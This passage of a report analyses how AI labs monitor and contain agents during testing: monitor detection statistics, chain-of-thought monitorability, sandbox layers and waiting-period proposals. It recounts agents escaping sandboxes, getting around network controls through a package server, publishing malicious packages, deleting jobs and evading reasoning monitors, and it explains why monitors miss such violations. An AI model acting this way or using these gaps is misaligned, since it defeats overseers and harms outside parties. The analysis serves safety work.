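A monitor that recognises half of the harmful actions could therefore still miss the Opus 4.7 run 86% of the time. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to nearly all of its internal use of agents.

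Even if a monitor covered every action, the formula would not be safe to use, because a monitor's mistakes within a run often have the same cause. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of all harmful actions, and each harmful run contains 50 of them. If each harmful action independently has a 10% chance of being flagged, the monitor detects more than 99% of the harmful runs. If it instead flags every harmful action in one run out of ten and none in the others, it detects only 10% of them. A model that repeatedly describes its targets as simulated could produce the second pattern. In the bound 3/(nq), q must be the detection rate per violation, so a laboratory has to count whole incidents.

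Preventing harm is harder than detecting a run that contains a violation, because one successful action may be enough to cause harm. Mythos 5 published three versions of its malicious package. If auto mode had a 66% chance of blocking each upload, independently of the others, at least one would still have had a 71% chance of getting through.

The rule for ending a run also matters. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to approve the action. The chance of three consecutive denials somewhere in 400 actions is about 12%, again assuming independence and using the research model's block rate of 7%. A monitor that ended the run at the first denial would stop it after 14 actions on average.

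Counting whole incidents gives very little data. The offline monitor would have caught two of the three incidents, which suggests a detection probability q of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. Across that range of q, the upper bound on the violation rate after 3,000 tests with no detected violation runs from 0.1% to 1.1%. Catching all three incidents would be only weak evidence that the new blocking monitors are reliable, because a monitor with a detection probability of 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time.

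The calculation also treats the incidents as a random sample of future violations, which they are not. Anthropic designed the new monitors after these incidents, so the monitors, like the company's search of its transcripts, may miss unfamiliar violations. Testing on recorded transcripts also doesn't show whether a live agent would find a way around a block.

Companies also test their offline monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff have constructed to contain harmful actions. GovAI points out that the detection rates measured this way are useful only if the attacks resemble real ones. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only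 obvious cases.

Some activity may go entirely unmonitored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. No monitor covered it, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. In another case, a setting turned off the classifiers for biological hazards on traffic from about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. It also turned off the logging of flags, so the lack of flags during those months was not evidence of safety.

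### The cost of false alarms

Violations are rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Anthropic's July search found six affected runs among 141,006. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,410 false alarms, and only one flag in 236 would be real. Anthropic's offline system sends about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. At that pace, they would need about 28 weeks to review the flags, so a violation flagged at once could go unrecognised for that long.

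One remedy is to use two classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first can flag more because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If the first wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the overall false alarm rate is 0.1%. This cuts the 28 weeks of review to about three. But if each classifier independently catches 90% of violations, together they catch only 81%.

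UK AISI faced the same trade-off with a monitor that detects cheating in its tests. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples of cheating that staff had found by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

Reviewers can also become too quick to dismiss alarms. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed monitors' correct flags about defective training environments as false positives, which left the defects in place for longer.

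### Does stated reasoning remain informative?

Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. For instance, a model may write down a plan to cheat before any of its actions look suspicious.

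*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from the agent's reasoning. The reasoning must contain the relevant information in a form the monitor understands, but it need not be a complete account of the model's computation. For example, a model can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4 if the monitor already knows it.

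One monitorability score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor detects by the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Such scores are reliable only when the test includes enough real cases of misbehaviour. In one test, the model had mostly stopped the misbehaviour being measured by late in training, so the monitor was scoring random errors and monitorability seemed to fall.

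In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chain of thought, even when told that it was being monitored. This was reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning cannot easily hide a plan. There was less reason for reassurance after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forkast, the measure of control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI itself described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

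The cause of the decrease is disputed. Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which part of the network runs repeatedly. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this could hasten the loss of human oversight, because some of the model's reasoning no longer appears in writing. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, cited by Gizmodo, attributes the decrease to the models' greater intelligence rather than their architecture. Either way, the monitor has less to read during a test.

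OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors, largely in tests that instructed them to do so. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Less frequent misbehavior lowers the violation rate p, while the ability to hide reasoning lowers the detection probability q, so a clean record alone cannot show which has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

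Training can also make reasoning less informative. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, and it has since added technical safeguards.

### Has monitoring restored the missing signal?

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the 2026 incidents mainly on a lack of monitoring, telling Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." The replays give his view considerable support. Many of the dangerous actions were visible in the commands, and OpenAI estimates that a working alarm would have gone off before the break-in at Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute's quick shutdown after its alert also fits his view.

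Sceptics can point out that Anthropic's offline monitor missed the incident the company considers most worrying, and caught the research model only because the model had described the harm. If more capable models also become better at controlling their reasoning, monitors that depend on that reasoning will miss more violations by the models that can do the most damage. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceding that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

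How reliably live monitoring detects a violation depends largely on how the tester has defined one. If a test should have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a violation, whatever the model believes. A monitor can check this from network traffic, so live monitoring restores much of the missing signal. If the test needs the internet, the monitor has to judge whether each website, account or message is within the permitted scope. Mythos 5's reasoning led Anthropic's offline monitor to misjudge this. For such tests of unreleased models, Anthropic now decides case by case with its outside testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

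## How should AI tests be run when feedback is late or missing?

Testers should limit the possible harm before a test starts, because most AI tests don't provide the safety readings that safe exploration needs. Testers can restrict what the system can reach and how many runs await review. Waiting periods, planted violations and audits help with harm that someone can eventually notice. Containment and not running the test are the only protections against harm that nobody will ever notice.

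### Do AI tests meet the assumptions of safe exploration?

Every drone flight returned a safety reading, but an AI capability test returns a performance score, such as whether the agent found the hidden text. A run can end with a valid score while nobody knows whether the agent attacked someone outside the test.

Most runs don't show how close an agent came to violating a constraint. An agent that stayed in its sandbox may never have tried to leave, or may have almost escaped. Near misses give some indication, such as when Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found faulty sandbox settings that models had exploited without compromising anything outside. Simulations can help estimate how often a model would cause harm. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer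 models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate on the real internet could be different.

A laboratory can wait for a test's results before deciding what to do next, but the agent keeps acting while the test is running. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a review immediately after such a run could come a day too late.

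Transcripts usually show which run took an action, but shared resources can obscure this. At OpenAI, many workloads used the same credential for the package server, so the credential alone could not identify the run.

Conditions also change between tests, because each new model may do things that earlier ones did not. AISI kept internet access open based on a judgment about weaker models, which in SafeOpt's terms means it applied a certificate for an earlier constraint function to a new one.

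SafeOpt also needs a safe starting point and a limit on how quickly danger can grow between similar settings. A sandbox can be the starting point if it really is sealed. The limit is harder to justify because a small change can sharply increase the danger. A network connection is either open or closed, and at Anthropic a fictional company name that matched a real web address was enough to turn an exercise into an attack.

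The theorem therefore doesn't apply to AI tests, but safe exploration can still be a useful model for them. Chen and colleagues' work on harmless answers shows that it can apply directly to a language model when safety verdicts are plentiful and prompt. Safe exploration's basic rule, to expand only as far as the results already received support, is sensible even without a proof.

The case for relying on containment is that a capable agent may look for gaps in any other protection. AISI concludes that evaluations should assume this and limit in advance what an agent can do. Testers can combine containment with step-by-step exploration. Harm to an outsider may take months to surface, but an attempt to connect to an outside address succeeds or fails within seconds. Testers can therefore explore the container's limits gradually and rely on the container to cap the harm they can't observe.

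### Containment and reversible tests

A container needs several layers that don't share a weakness. On 9 July, an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. A separate network control blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got around that control through the package server, which both layers allowed it to use. Two layers that each fail in 1% of runs will both fail in one run in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but in up to 1% of runs if a single flaw opens both.

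Anthropic now asks its outside testers to check the sandbox before relying on it. The tested model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The check is run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers must also confirm that the task has a solution, since agents given impossible tasks often look for a way around the rules. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if the sandbox fails to block access.

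Testers can also begin with tests whose effects they can undo. In the safest version, another AI model invents the result of every command, so no real system can be damaged. Anthropic used this method on a model it had deliberately trained in 80 environments that rewarded cheating. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Testers could next use a sealed sandbox that staff can delete, then allow access to a short list of outside addresses, and open internet access only at the end.

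Some changes to a model can also be undone. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version.

### A testing plan with numbers

Suppose a laboratory starts 200 runs a week and reviews each one four weeks later, and 0.1% of runs cause a violation. At any time, 800 runs await review. The expected number of violations among them is 0.8, and the chance of at least one is about 55%. If the laboratory allows only 100 unreviewed runs, the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance to about 10%.

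With a four-week lag, this cap permits only 25 new runs a week. To keep running 200 a week, the laboratory has to finish each review within half a week. If transcripts are waiting in a queue, extra reviewers can clear the backlog once, and the weekly workload then returns to what it was before. But if the harm takes four weeks to appear, extra reviewers can't shorten the lag.

The cap also limits the damage if the laboratory has underestimated the violation rate. At the 21% rate AISI found with Mythos 5, 800 unreviewed runs would contain 168 violations, 100 would contain 21, and 10 would contain about two. A laboratory could start each new model with a cap of 10 and raise it as more runs are reviewed without finding violations.

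The cap helps much less if reviewers miss violations. Suppose the laboratory stops testing as soon as a review finds one, and reviewers detect each violation with probability q. On average, 1/q violations occur up to and including the first one they will detect, and others occur while that run awaits review:

| Detection probability q | Expected violations before testing stops, 800 unreviewed runs | With a cap of 100 |
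|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| 0 | Testing never stops | Testing never stops |

At q = 0.1, nearly all the harm comes from violations that reviewers miss, so the laboratory gains more from better detection than from a lower cap.

### Why waiting cannot reveal hidden harm

A waiting period extends the staggered dosing of drug trials to whole stages of testing. The laboratory finishes one stage, waits until most violations would have come to light, and only then starts the next. If F(t) is the share of detectable violations that surface within t days, the share of all violations still unknown after the wait is

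1 − q·F(t).

Since F(t) can't exceed 1, this share never falls below 1 − q. Suppose 80% of violations eventually come to light, half of them within 30 days, and half of the remainder in each further 30 days:

| Length of wait | Still unknown if q = 0.8 | Still unknown if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 78% | 100% |
| 28 days | 62% | 100% |
| 60 days | 40% | 100% |
| 90 days | 30% | 100% |
| 1 year | 20% | 100% |

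The last column applies to a secret copy of a model's weights that leaves no trace. For harms that surface, existing guidance is close to the shorter periods in the table. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluation methods.

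A 90-day wait would have been longer than the detection lags at OpenAI and AISI, but not the much longer lag for Anthropic's January break-in. That lag was long mainly because nobody was looking, so a short wait with a thorough search can be better than a long wait without one.

Planted violations can be used to measure how thorough the search is. If reviewers catch all of 10 planted cases, q could still be as low as 0.74 at 95% confidence. They would have to catch 59 out of 59 to raise that lower limit to 0.95, which would take about 30 weeks for a laboratory that plants two cases a week. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, since the test is partly meant to measure whether they dismiss correct alarms. Anthropic's deliberately misaligned model could supply more realistic cases than staff can write by hand, although it too would produce only the kinds of misbehaviour it had learned.

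Auditing old records can reveal incidents that the original review missed. If Anthropic had searched its transcripts at the end of every quarter, it could have found the January break-in by about the end of March. But it missed that incident in its first search in July, so a laboratory should also re-audit the same records as its methods improve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests quicker initial inquiries to establish the basic facts.

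### What the testers changed after the incidents

All three organisations have tightened containment and added monitoring. Some of the changes at OpenAI and AISI are still in progress.

| Missing assumption | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting point is safe | Two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk tests | No internet access by default, and an escape test beforehand | Finer network controls, and internet access only with a justification |
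| Every run returns a safety reading | Monitoring of all work in which a model can use tools, as a goal | Automated review of most internal use of agents | An audit of past evaluations |
| The reading arrives before the next action | Alerts within 30 minutes, and a tool to stop tests by type | A classifier that blocks the action and ends the task | Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test |
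| Conditions stay the same | Regular automated attacks on its own controls | A check of the sandbox before every evaluation | Extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable |

OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads, which should make actions easier to trace to a particular run. It plans to use tripwires and automated probes to test whether controls and alarms work, much as planted violations do.

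Containment failed for different reasons at each organization, so the most important change differs too. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so requiring staff to justify access addresses the cause. Anthropic had allowed it by mistake and believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, so its most relevant change is the check before each evaluation. Neither rule would have been enough at OpenAI, where agents escaped an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. OpenAI therefore needs several layers of containment, so that the others still hold if one fails.

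None of these lists of changes includes a cap on unreviewed runs. Monitors that block actions make a cap less necessary, but only for violations they detect.

### A 60 to 90 day wait before building the next model

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, Amodei outlined legislation to achieve this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Among other measures, it would limit recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI models to build better ones. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first.

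Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights and improve alignment.

The proposed wait would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because it restricts research on future models but allows evaluations to continue. It would give testers more time to find a model's flaws before the model helps build its successor. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version that forbids all internal use except safety testing until a fixed time after the developer files a fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor. The fingerprint links the test results to one version of the model. The wait would start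 at 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface.

Several critics consider Amodei's wait too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, while the six-week training delay would gain only two or three days. Both estimates rely on models from the AI Futures Project, which published Lifland's analysis, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international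 slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the 14-day commitment would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models.

Others object to delaying a model's public release while the laboratory keeps using it internally. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants the public to use a model for at least 90 days before it may help build the next, arguing that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. Millions of users would probably find problems that a laboratory misses, which raises q, but they would also be exposed to any harm the safeguards fail to stop. Keeping a model private also has risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that testing before release does little against the theft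 of weights, and nothing against misuse by employees if the testing starts after they have access. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore warns against postponing only the public release.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report this objection in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* and note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Sacks's objection applies more to mandatory audits than to the wait, which covers only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities.

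### What caution costs

Less realistic tests can miss dangerous abilities. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. A model that needs to look up a known weakness or download a tool might fail in a sealed sandbox but succeed after release. The developer would then have chosen safeguards that were too weak.

Testers can copy tools and web pages into the sandbox, but every service they add gives agents another possible way out. Some of OpenAI's workloads had a web cache that gave them controlled access to online material. In May, agents used the cache to publish material as well as read it. They used Hugging Face credentials they had found online to create a repository and a small program that relayed web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but it now lets high-risk tests use the cache only for specific workflows.

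Delay is a problem too, because developers use test results to choose safeguards. An evaluation of 1,600 runs takes eight weeks at 200 runs a week, but 64 weeks at 25 runs a week. By then the results might describe an outdated model, since Amodei says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a strong reason to meet a cap by reviewing faster where possible.

Testers can avoid some of the trade-off by asking whether a more realistic test could change a decision. If a model completes an attack in a sealed network, its developer already knows that the model needs strong safeguards, so opening the network adds risk but little information. If the model fails only because it lacks a tool, testers can add the tool to the sandbox and repeat the run. Open access is hardest to replace when the ability being tested involves other people, such as persuading a software maintainer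 to accept malicious code, because a simulated maintainer may not react like a real one.
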